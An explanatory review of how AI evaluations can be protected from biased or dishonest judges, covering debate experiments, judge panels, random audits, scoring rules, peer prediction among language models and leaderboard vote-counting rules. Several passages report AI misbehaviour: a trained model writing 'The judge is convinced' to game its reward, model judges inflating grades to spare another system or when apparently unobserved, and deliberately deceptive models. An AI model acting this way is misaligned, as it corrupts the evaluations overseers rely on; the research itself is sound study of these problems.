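| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold a true belief about the topic | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold a false belief about the topic | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to hold a false belief about the topic | 4% | 20% |

The human judges' improvement was statistically significant, but they started out worse than chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final 58% has a margin of error of about ten points and isn't clearly better than guessing. The models could already answer many of the questions, so debate had less to add. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling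 right answers from wrong ones.

Style can also sway sincere judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or presenting its favored information early. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. A typical trick probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six model judges.

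Models can learn to manipulate judges during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems, using a model judge's verdicts as the reward. A model trained without an opponent learned to win over the judge instead of solving the problems, for example by writing "The judge is convinced" in its answer. Adding an opponent reduced this problem. Letting the first model rebut the opponent's criticism helped most when the judge was weak. Accuracy was nearly the same with a weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

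None of these experiments appears to have given a judge a reason to want one side to win. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50, plus a $0.50 accuracy bonus for naming the real culprit. The experiments therefore measure how well judges avoid mistakes and resist persuasion, but provide almost no evidence about misreporting.

The closest thing to a test is the part of Carro and colleagues' experiment in which they told models what to believe. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time without such instructions, so it evidently knew most of the answers. When they instructed it to hold a false general belief, it was right only 13% of the time, and debate did not restore its accuracy. They had also instructed it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been balancing conflicting instructions instead of changing their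 beliefs. If so, these judges were playing a role, and a better argument may not have affected how they played it.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by repeating Liu and colleagues' study and paying some judges an extra ten cents whenever the first speaker won, and others whenever the second did. Ten cents on top of a 50-cent accuracy bonus is a stake of 0.2, so the simple model predicts that verdicts will change only when judges are between 40% and 60% sure that the first speaker is right. People may not behave that way, since some would refuse to lie for ten cents and others might persuade themselves that the side they were paid to favor had argued better. The same design would also work for model judges, which earlier experiments found sometimes change their grades when a low score would harm another system.

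### Panels of judges

A panel can outvote a judge who has a stake in the outcome, provided the other judges don't share that stake. Suppose one judge always votes for debater A, who is right in half of all debates. The other judges are honest, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Judges on the panel | Correct verdicts, all honest | Correct verdicts, one always votes for A |
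|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |

Three judges are enough to undo most of the damage from one bad judge, and seven undo nearly all of it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the judges wanted to be right, majority votes were correct 43% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving confident judges more weight raised the final figure to about 65%. But confidence weighting is risky if a judge has a stake in the outcome, because that judge can claim to be certain.

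Panels of models gain much less than panels of independent judges would, because their members make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of judges built from the same model had a correlation of about 0.95 for one model family and 0.7 for another, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, seven judges whose errors correlate at 0.95 are worth about as much as one independent judge. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

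Members of a panel can also share a stake in the verdict. If a model is reluctant to have another system shut down, seven copies of it will all share that reluctance, and seven employees of a company may all want the verdict that helps its share price. A panel protects against this only if its members' interests differ, which is harder to arrange than hiring more people.

Judges on a panel should probably vote before they discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, while those in the majority did so 5% of the time. For seven-judge panels drawn from a mix of five models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But discussion also gives a judge with a stake in the outcome a chance to win over the other judges.

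### Random audits

A developer could also recheck a random sample of verdicts and penalize judges for wrong ones. If the chance of an audit is q and the penalty is F, the judge in the earlier example picks B only if

p > (1 + b/(1 + qF))/2

When b = 0.2, a 5% chance of an audit with a penalty of 20 lowers the bar from 60% to 55%, and a penalty of 180 lowers it to 51%. Audits therefore shrink the range of close cases in which a judge gains by lying, but never eliminate it. Large penalties also fall on honest judges who make mistakes, and may discourage people from judging difficult debates.

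The harder problem is that an auditor needs to know the right answer, while debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. One solution is to mix in debates on questions the developer has already settled at great expense. These debates must look like the others, because a judge that can identify them can answer them honestly and lie about the rest. Some model judges have similarly inflated scores only when they inferred that they were unobserved.

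Another check is to show the same transcript to a second judge. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar test for a model that predicts human verdicts, in which the model and a human judge the same debate to see whether they agree. This takes little time because debates are short. But agreement is reassuring only if the human has no stake in the outcome, since a model trained on a biased judge's verdicts will closely agree with that judge.

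## Paying or scoring judges so that honesty is their best choice

Most judges don't care which side wins, so they have no reason to lie, but they also have little reason to read carefully. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example from the news site Slashdot, where users earned points for rating comments. Staff noticed ratings coming in faster than anyone could have read the comments, which they called "vote dumping". A flat fee per comparison encourages judges to rush in the same way. To reward care and honesty, the payment has to depend on what the judge reports.

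### Checking some reports against known answers

The simplest method is the spot check. It works like the random audits of debate judges, except that the developer pays judges a bonus for matching trusted experts instead of penalizing them for errors.

Suppose that reading carefully costs a labeler 10 cents' worth of time and gives the right answer 70% of the time, while guessing is right half the time. If a match earns $5, reading adds $1 to the expected bonus on a checked comparison. The labeler can't tell which comparisons the developer will check, so reading is worthwhile if

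chance of a check × $1 > $0.10

Checking slightly more than one comparison in ten is therefore enough. With a bonus of $50, one in a hundred would do.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown derive the general form of this condition in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). They point out that honest effort is then a dominant strategy, because a labeler's pay doesn't depend on what other labelers do. They had already used such a system for three years in a large class where students graded each other's work and teaching assistants supplied the trusted grades.

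A bonus for matching gives the developer only a yes or a no. A labeler who is 70% sure of A and one who is 99% sure both report A. To learn how sure they are, the developer can ask for a probability and pay by a proper scoring rule, a payment that is highest in expectation when the forecast is the forecaster's real belief. Under the logarithmic rule,

payment = ln(probability the judge gave to the answer that was in fact better)

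The table shows what a judge who is 70% sure of A can expect from different reports.

| Reported chance that A is better | Payment if A is better | Payment if B is better | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

Judges do best by reporting honestly. The developer can add a fixed amount to every payment so that judges rarely lose money, or multiply all the payments to increase the reward for honesty, and the honest report is still best. But no fixed amount can cover the infinite loss of a judge who reports 100% and is wrong. A rule based on squared error, like the one Hao and Duan use to weight labelers, also makes the honest report best and avoids infinite losses. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment that found essentially no difference between the probabilities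 people gave under the common rules.

All this requires a right answer. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) explains that proper scoring rules are for settings where the person paying eventually learns what happened. Judging which of two condolence letters was kinder is not such a setting, because nobody will ever learn the answer for certain.

### Why paying for agreement fails

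When the correct answer is unknown, the developer can only compare a labeler's report with other labelers' reports. Paying labelers for agreement, the obvious method, can make lying profitable.

Suppose labelers know that answer A always comes from a newer model, which gives the better answer in 80% of comparisons. Each labeler's reading points to the better answer 70% of the time. One labeler reads both answers and prefers B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better anyway is

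(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and the chance that another labeler's reading favors A is

0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3 = 0.55

If agreement earns $1, reporting B earns 45 cents on average and reporting A earns 55, so the labeler reports A. Labelers whose reading favors A also report A, so the developer pays every labeler the full $1 and learns nothing from their reports.

This is a misreport even though the labeler thinks A is probably better. The developer asked what the labeler found on reading the two answers, and already knows the newer model's record. If ten labelers adjust their reports to fit that record, the developer counts the same evidence ten times.

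### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction methods reward a judge's report according to how it relates to other judges' reports, without needing a known right answer. In the version by Miller and colleagues, who named the approach, the developer treats each report as a forecast of what another judge will say and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

In the example, the developer treats a report of A as a forecast that the other labeler will choose A with a 66% chance, and a report of B as a forecast of 55%. These are the true chances for a labeler whose reading favors A and one whose reading favors B. Under the logarithmic rule, a labeler who prefers B therefore scores −0.69 on average by reporting B, against −0.71 by reporting A. The labeler doesn't have to do this arithmetic, but has to trust the developer to do it correctly.

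This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no judge can gain by being dishonest if the other judges are honest. That is a weaker guarantee than making honesty a dominant strategy, which would be a judge's best choice whatever the others did. The developer must also know the 80% and 70% figures in advance.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, works without those figures. It asks each judge for a verdict and for a forecast of how the other judges will vote. The payment for a verdict is

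ln(actual share of votes / share that judges forecast)

so a verdict earns money if it is more common than people expected. Labelers whose reading favors B also expect more votes for B than other labelers do. With many labelers in the example, one who prefers B can expect about +0.07 for saying so and −0.17 for reporting A. A second payment rewards accurate forecasts. According to MIT's *bayesian truth serum*, researchers there have applied the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting. It suits a survey better than an arena, because it needs a large number of people to judge the same item, and an arena usually gets one vote on each pair of answers.

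The scoring method in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) needs only a few judges per comparison, and they report only their verdicts. A judge gains a point for agreeing with another judge on the same comparison, and loses a point if their verdict on one comparison matches the other judge's verdict on a different one. This penalty subtracts the agreement that would have happened anyway.

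In the example, 62% of honest reports favor A and 38% favor B. If each report counts once towards a gain and once towards a loss, the expected scores are as follows.

| Labeler's reading favors | Labeler reports | Chance of agreeing on the same comparison | Chance of agreeing across different comparisons | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0.45 | 0.38 | +0.07 |
| B | A | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.07 |
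| A | A | 0.66 | 0.62 | +0.04 |
| A | B | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.04 |

Labelers who always report A agree with each other every time, but their gains and losses cancel, so they finish with zero points. Tossing a coin also earns zero on average. An honest labeler averages about 0.05 points per comparison, so at $2 a point the pay just covers 10 cents' worth of effort. After 100 comparisons, roughly one honest labeler in five would have a negative total through bad luck, so a developer shouldn't dismiss someone over one such result.

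Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays the judges more. This equilibrium is essentially the only one if every comparison has even a small chance of including a trusted judge. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that judges don't know whom the system will compare them with.

### Payments designed for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that all tasks are alike before anyone looks at them. Comparisons among several answers violate this assumption because the results of some affect what to expect from others. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X probably beats Z.

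Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this into a payment. Suppose one labeler compares answers X and Y. Two other labelers compare a third answer, Z, with each of them. If the first labeler says X is better than Y, the payment is

- +2 if Z beat Y but lost to X
- −2 if Z beat X but lost to Y
- 0 if Z won both comparisons or lost both.

If the first labeler says Y is better, the signs reverse. The payment works because a labeler who finds X better than Y has learned that X is probably strong and Y probably weak. If all rankings of the three answers are equally likely, Z beats Y in two of the three rankings that place X above Y, but beats X in only one. The labeler therefore expects a positive payment for telling the truth and a negative one for lying. In effect, the rule pays people for reports that fit into a consistent ranking.

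Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under a broad class of models that includes Bradley-Terry. No other equilibrium in which everybody uses the same strategy pays more. An equilibrium in which everybody reports the opposite of what they think pays the same, but it is hard to see how labelers would settle on it. The developer has to arrange the extra comparisons with Z, which multiplies the number of comparisons by at most six.

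The researchers tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With the real rankings, more than 75% of people earned a positive average payment. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones, about half did. A person who answered at random while everyone else was honest also earned less. But the participants were all women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on the task. The researchers chose a uniform group to fit the theory, though in further tests on more varied groups the payment still favored honesty.

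The theory assumes that people's tastes are similar. When tastes are polarized, a labeler whose pay depends on two people from the opposite camp may earn more by hiding a preference. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for the quality of chatbot answers but not for political opinions, where a labeler is most likely to want to steer a model. They also assume that labelers care only about the payment, which they say leaves out anyone who wants to distort the ranking.

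Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods proposed since 2004 and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. Simplicity matters because labelers who don't understand how a payment works may not believe that honesty maximizes it.

### Agreeing without reading

If the developer has no information besides the judges' reports, honesty is never the only equilibrium, because a judge gains nothing by reading the content when every other judge ignores it.

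The methods above make crude versions of this, such as always reporting A, unprofitable. But judges can see more than the quality they are supposed to assess. In Gao and colleagues' example of essays, length and formatting are obvious at a glance. Suppose the longer answer is A half the time, and length is unrelated to quality. If every labeler votes for the longer answer, their votes always match on the same comparison and match half the time across different comparisons. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each labeler earns 0.5 points per comparison, about ten times as much as an honest reader in the earlier example, for almost no work.

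Gao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any method that uses only judges' reports, works with three or more judges and requires no advance knowledge of how their opinions are distributed. For each such method, there are situations in which all the judges would be better off reporting some shared signal that takes little effort to observe, and the method cannot distinguish which signal it is rewarding.

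Many people already favor long answers, so a payment for predictable reports would reinforce that habit even if the labelers didn't conspire. In some of the experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, participants reported truthfully, but in another they settled on uninformative reports.

Spot checks work better alone than combined with peer prediction. In the earlier example, labelers received a $5 bonus for matching the experts and a fixed payment for unchecked comparisons, and checking just over 10% of comparisons was enough to persuade a labeler to read carefully. If the developer instead scores the unchecked comparisons by peer prediction at $2 a point, and all the other labelers vote for the longer answer, a labeler who starts reading carefully gains $1 on each checked comparison but loses $1 on each unchecked one. The developer would then have to check more than 55% of comparisons to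 persuade that labeler to read.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result, covering every peer prediction method of this kind that they knew of. Spot checks with flat pay need no more checks than spot checks combined with peer prediction, and they provide a stronger guarantee. A developer who can afford some checks should probably spend money on those first. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful when there are many tasks, and they may still be right if checks are very expensive and bonuses have to stay small.

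Judges might also collude deliberately. To counter this, Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until the reports are in, then randomly choosing another judge to compare each judge with, so that the two can't coordinate. They also suggest funding each judge's payment from another judge's account, so that the group as a whole can't profit from colluding, although a few members might still profit at the others' expense.

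### Peer prediction between language models

A weak language model may be unable to judge a stronger one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to avoid asking the weak model for a verdict. The models being evaluated, called participants, all answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, only has to predict text.

In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. The scoring has three steps:

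1. The expert reads the question and assigns a probability to the target's answer.
2. The expert reads the source's answer too, and assigns a new probability to the target's answer.
3. The source's score is ln(new probability) − ln(old probability).

The expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how the target tends to respond. Participants take turns in every role, and a participant's final score combines its scores from all the rounds it plays as the source.

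Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the target answered Canberra. The expert initially gives that answer a 20% chance. If the source also says Canberra and the expert raises that to 60%, the source earns ln 3, or about 1.1. If the source makes a convincing case for Sydney and the expert drops to 10%, the source loses about 0.7. The expert may never find out that Canberra is correct.

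The first of Qiu and colleagues' two theorems, adapted from earlier work, assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answers and honest predictions are then an equilibrium, and no one earns a higher reward in any other equilibrium. This holds because altering an answer can't add information to it, so the altered version can't help a well-informed expert more than the original. A logarithmic scoring rule gives the experts a reason to report their true probabilities, but in the experiments the team assumed that the experts were honest.

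The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that everyone's beliefs come from the same population. With enough participants and experts, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying. The number required of each is

16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I limits how strongly one participant's answer can be related to another's, and L limits how far beliefs can differ. |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a question with four options, setting I + L = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Part of the proof has ε² in place of ε, which would make the number larger. The main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so evidence that the method works with so few people has to come from the experiments rather than the guarantee.

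### What the experiments found

In the training experiment, the team first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer prediction scores, using SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, as the expert. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on grades from an ordinary model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

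Another experiment tested, on questions from 85 fields, whether peer prediction scores could separate honest participants from ones instructed to give false but convincing answers. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The pattern also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training from human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

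Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising result by comparing the expert to a juror. An informant's testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone, but a weak juror relies on it. Honest testimony then greatly improves the juror's predictions and false testimony greatly worsens them, so the difference between the two scores grows.

Using a weak expert does more than save money, because strong experts sometimes gave perverse results. A test with participants of up to 8 billion parameters measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

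| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. All the correlations look low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no measure. Size doesn't fully explain the results. In another test, an expert with 1.5 billion parameters scored the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model above the deceptive one on 77% of questions, while a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family did so on only 44%. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one. That is sensible, but the method still depends on some known answers.

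It also works much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Most questions from arena users are more like those in the humanities and general knowledge.

### Shared beliefs and shared mistakes

Most of these guarantees rely on judges having similar starting beliefs, and in Miller and colleagues' version the developer must also know those beliefs. In the earlier example, suppose a labeler has private reasons to think the newer model is better 95% of the time instead of 80%. After a reading that favors B, this labeler still expects a 66% chance that another labeler will choose A. The developer treats a report of A as that same 66% forecast, so the labeler reports A. Miller and colleagues suggest letting judges state their starting beliefs before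 they see the answers, so that the developer can score them correctly. This would be reasonable for a panel of paid reviewers but tedious for someone choosing between two chatbot answers.

Models raise the opposite problem, since their beliefs may be too similar. Their mistakes overlap even across companies, as they do on panels of model judges. If most participants believe the same popular myth, a source that repeats it will help the expert predict the others, and may outscore a source that corrects it. Like the length of an answer in Gao and colleagues' argument, a shared mistake gives participants an easy way to agree that has nothing to do with the truth.

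Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can still do well, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This requires the source to work out the likely mistake from the correct answer, which seems plausible for a common algebra mistake but less so for an obscure false date.

The experiments address part of the concern. They included participants from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, so that a score could not just reward similarity to an honest majority. Weak experts still resisted deception better. However, models instructed to lie may tell different lies, whereas models that share a false belief will all state the same one.

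The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive and on the size of the expert. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, a single participant that switched from honesty to deception generally lost points, even when the other three were lying. Qiu and colleagues call collusion an open problem. For now, peer prediction looks most useful as a second opinion alongside ordinary judges, on technical questions and with participants from several developers.

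### Paying judges who care about the outcome

A judge with a stake in the outcome weighs the payment against what a false report would bring. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying the payments until honesty is worth more than any stake up to a size the designer chooses.

Making honesty the better choice can become expensive. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the labeler who preferred B gave up about 0.13 points by reporting A. If the false report is worth $10 to that labeler, each point must be worth about $75 to offset that gain. The developer can recover the average cost by charging labelers a fixed fee, but few people would take a job in which bad luck could cost them $75 on a single comparison.

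Another approach is to charge judges for their influence. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, people report how much they value each outcome. The organizer picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each person for the loss they cause everyone else. Researchers have proposed such charges for training from human feedback.

In the earlier example, labeler 1 gets 0.5 from answer A and 0.75 from answer B, while labeler 2 gets 0.5 from A and nothing from B. If both are honest, A wins. Labeler 1 pays nothing, because A would also have won on labeler 2's report alone. Labeler 2 pays 0.25, because B would have won on labeler 1's report alone, and labeler 1 would have been better off by that amount. If labeler 1 lies to make B win, labeler 2 loses 0.5, so labeler 1 must pay 0.5. Labeler 1 is then left with 0.25, compared with 0.5 for being honest. In the semicolon example, the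 eleventh labeler would have to pay 9 to gain 0.01.

With such charges, honesty is a dominant strategy, and the developer can still choose the answer with the highest total reward. None of the strategyproof methods without payments could guarantee that choice. But this works only if labelers can express the value of a chatbot's behavior in money and are willing to pay for it, and labelers who work for a wage would not expect to be charged. A rich campaign could also pay the charge to influence the result.

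Two labelers can avoid the charge by working together. Suppose a twelfth labeler joins the eleventh and both claim a value of 10 for semicolons. Either claim alone would beat the 9 points for accurate answers. Removing one of the two labelers wouldn't change the outcome, so neither pays anything.

These charges fit a leaderboard even less well, because they are based only on losses to other judges. If a false ranking misleads a hospital that is choosing a model, the charges leave out the hospital's loss because the hospital didn't vote.

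A bonus for honest voting wouldn't stop a determined provider either. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, 3,127 false votes lifted a model from fifth place to first. If first place is worth $1 million to the provider, each false vote is worth about $320. Giving up a five-cent bonus on each vote would cost the provider about $156 in total.

To make each false vote cost the voter $320 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Arena would have to pay about $2,400 per point. Honest voters would then earn around $120 per vote on average, or about $600 million for 5 million votes, which is roughly six times Arena's annual revenue. If Arena charged a fee to recover that money, volunteers who came for a free chatbot would risk losing more than $2,000 each time they voted.

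## Aggregation rules that limit the effect of false reports

An arena that can't afford to pay for honest votes can still change how it counts votes. No reasonable counting rule prevents all gains from misreporting, but rules differ in how many false reports a manipulator needs and how much the manipulator must know about other people's votes. Every rule has drawbacks, and some block one kind of manipulation but make another easier.

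### Deciding each pair by majority

In the five-voter example, A's two supporters lifted A to first place by falsely reporting that C was better than B. This reduced B's total wins, but B still beat both A and C by 3–2. A rule based only on who wins each pair would have kept B first.

One such rule, the Copeland rule, gives each candidate a point for every rival it beats by a majority and half a point for a tie (*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, 2024). B scores 2, A scores 1 and C scores 0, with or without the false reports. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) lists several other rules for ranking language models, including Kemeny–Young, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Kemeny–Young also keeps B first, because the ranking B, A, C contradicts four of the falsified votes and A, B, C contradicts five.

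A's supporters could not have won under either rule. They were already voting for A over B, so they could only try to make B lose to C. But the three voters who preferred B to A were a majority, and they also preferred B to C.

The drawback is that a majority on one pair uses no information from votes on other pairs. Five million votes spread evenly over all pairs of 300 models come to about 110 per pair. Neighboring models near the top of Arena are about 3 points apart, so the better one should win 50.4% of the time. With 110 votes, the majority would favor the worse model almost half the time, and getting the order right 95% of the time would take around 36,000 votes on that pair. Bradley-Terry scores need far fewer because they pool all of a model's votes, but this pooling also lets false votes about C hurt B.

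False votes on the pair itself become more powerful. If 100 votes split 51–49, three false votes for the trailing side can reverse the result. A manipulator would see a given pair once in about 45,000 draws if the site drew pairs evenly, but more often if it favored close rivals.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Majority rules can also reward false reports if C has some real support. Suppose four voters rank A over B over C, three rank B over A over C, and two rank C over B over A. A's four supporters then falsely report that C is better than B.

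| | Honest reports | After four false reports |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 5–4 | B wins 5–4 |
| A against C | A wins 7–2 | A wins 7–2 |
| B against C | B wins 7–2 | C wins 6–3 |

With honest reports, B beats both rivals. After the false reports, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, so all three tie under the Copeland rule. Kemeny–Young picks the ranking A, C, B, which contradicts ten votes, over B, A, C, which contradicts twelve, so A wins, as its supporters wanted.

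Under the majority rule, they needed all four false reports to move B out of first place. Three would have produced a tie between those two rankings, and two would have left B in first. If the site had ranked the models by total wins, two false reports would have been enough, because B led by only 12 wins to 11 in the honest reports.

Cycles can also arise from honest votes. If three models are equally good and chance decides each majority, they form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that statistical models designed to capture cycles predicted new Arena votes hardly any better than models without that feature, so lasting cycles are probably uncommon there. A site would still need a rule for cycles that arise by chance.

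### Publishing a set of winners

A maximal lottery deals with cycles by giving each model a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly pick a model, and a vote drawn at random from that pair's record decides who wins. A player who picks models with these probabilities does at least as well as any opponent on average. If one model beats every rival, it gets a probability of 100%.

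In the nine-voter example, honest reports give B a 100% chance. The four false reports change this to 56% for B, 33% for A and 11% for C. A voter who cares only about A coming first gains a one-in-three chance of that. But A's supporters also risk getting C, their last choice. If A is worth 1 to them and C is worth 0, lying raises their expected value only if B is worth less than 0.75.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change in the mix of prompts can greatly change a maximal lottery's result. In its example, English speakers prefer X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z, each by 80–20. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer Z to X by 80–20, which creates a cycle. If 51% of the votes on each pair are English, X beats both rivals and gets all of the lottery's probability. At 49%, Z narrowly beats X, and X's probability drops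 to just under half. A manipulator could cause that drop by adding a few Spanish prompts, even if every vote were honest.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which chooses the probabilities that do best under the least favorable mix of groups. In the example, it gives X two-thirds and Y one-third, and wins at least 40% of the time against any model in either language. X alone would win only 20% of the time against Z in Spanish. When they split Arena's votes by language, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

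Adding prompts in one language no longer helps a manipulator, because the robust lottery already accounts for every mix of the chosen groups. But a small group can affect the result as much as a large one, so false votes are likely to be most effective in the language with the fewest honest voters. The site would also have to give up its numbered list, which some readers would miss, but people may have less reason to cheat for a place among four winners than for first place.

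### Giving less weight to wins by weak models

Fleisig and colleagues propose a smaller change that keeps the Bradley-Terry model. The site first ranks the models by how many rivals each one beats head to head. It then multiplies every win by the winner's weight before calculating the scores:

weight = (1 − β) + β/r

Here r is the winner's place in the first ranking, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. When β is 0, all wins count equally. When β is 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1, a win by the second as 0.625 and a win by the tenth as 0.325. A provider that enters copies of a weak model to take wins from its rivals therefore gains less from each win.

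They call this harmonic weighting, after a voting rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The Pacific island of Nauru elects its parliament this way, while Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite research finding that tactical voting and nomination worked in Kiribati but seemed far less effective in Nauru.

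The results on leaderboard data were mixed. The team reran its experiment with added copies at several values of β. The last column here expresses their measure of agreement with the ordinary ranking as a number of model pairs, out of 1,485.

| β | Largest rise | Average rise | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | About 5 |
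| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | About 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | About 40 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | About 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which nearly halves the largest rise but slightly increases the average rise. A cautious site might choose 0.5, which reduces both rises and reorders half as many pairs. The full adjustment may do worse because the copies also change the first ranking. Ten copies placed just above a rival can push the rival from 5th to 15th, which cuts the weight of its wins from 1/5 to 1/15.

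They did not test the method against false votes. It works in the five-voter example, where B leads A by about 60 points with β at 0.75, despite the false reports. But this depends on the site making its first ranking by the number of rivals beaten. If it used total wins, A would already be first in that ranking, and the false reports would succeed again.

### Balancing the prompts

Harmonic weighting does not obviously limit the effect of supporters who choose prompts that suit their model. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes in Hungarian and 45% in all other languages. If Hungarian grows from 2% of the votes to 10%, the model's overall win rate rises from 45.3% to 46.5%, which is worth about 8 rating points. If each language has a fixed weight, the extra Hungarian votes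 do not raise the model's overall win rate.

Equal weights, however, give individual votes more influence in languages with few votes. With 100,000 votes in 40 languages, each language counts as much as 2,500 ordinary votes. In a language with only 20 votes, each vote counts as much as 125 ordinary votes, so a handful of false ones could substantially change the results. The site could merge small groups or weight each language by how much people use it. Whatever the weights, supporters could pick a specialty that the groups don't separate, such as geometry questions in English.

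Fleisig and colleagues also describe a version without fixed groups. It measures how similar each prompt and answer is to all the others and calculates scores from whole neighborhoods of similar answers, so repeating one kind of comparison has less and less effect. They did not test either version, and they present this one as a theoretical proposal, noting that calculating all the similarities may take a lot of computation.

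### Ratings that ignore copies

Other methods aim to keep the ranking from changing when near duplicates of an entry are added, a property that *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls clone consistency. Some voting rules, including maximal lotteries, have this property for models but not for prompts, because prompts act as votes and an election is supposed to count every vote.

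*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a game with three players. One player picks a model, a second picks a model to beat it, and a third picks a prompt and earns more when the two answers differ clearly in quality. The ratings come from an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by choosing differently. A prompt that appears 500 times counts 500 times in an average, but in this game the copies give the third player no new options.

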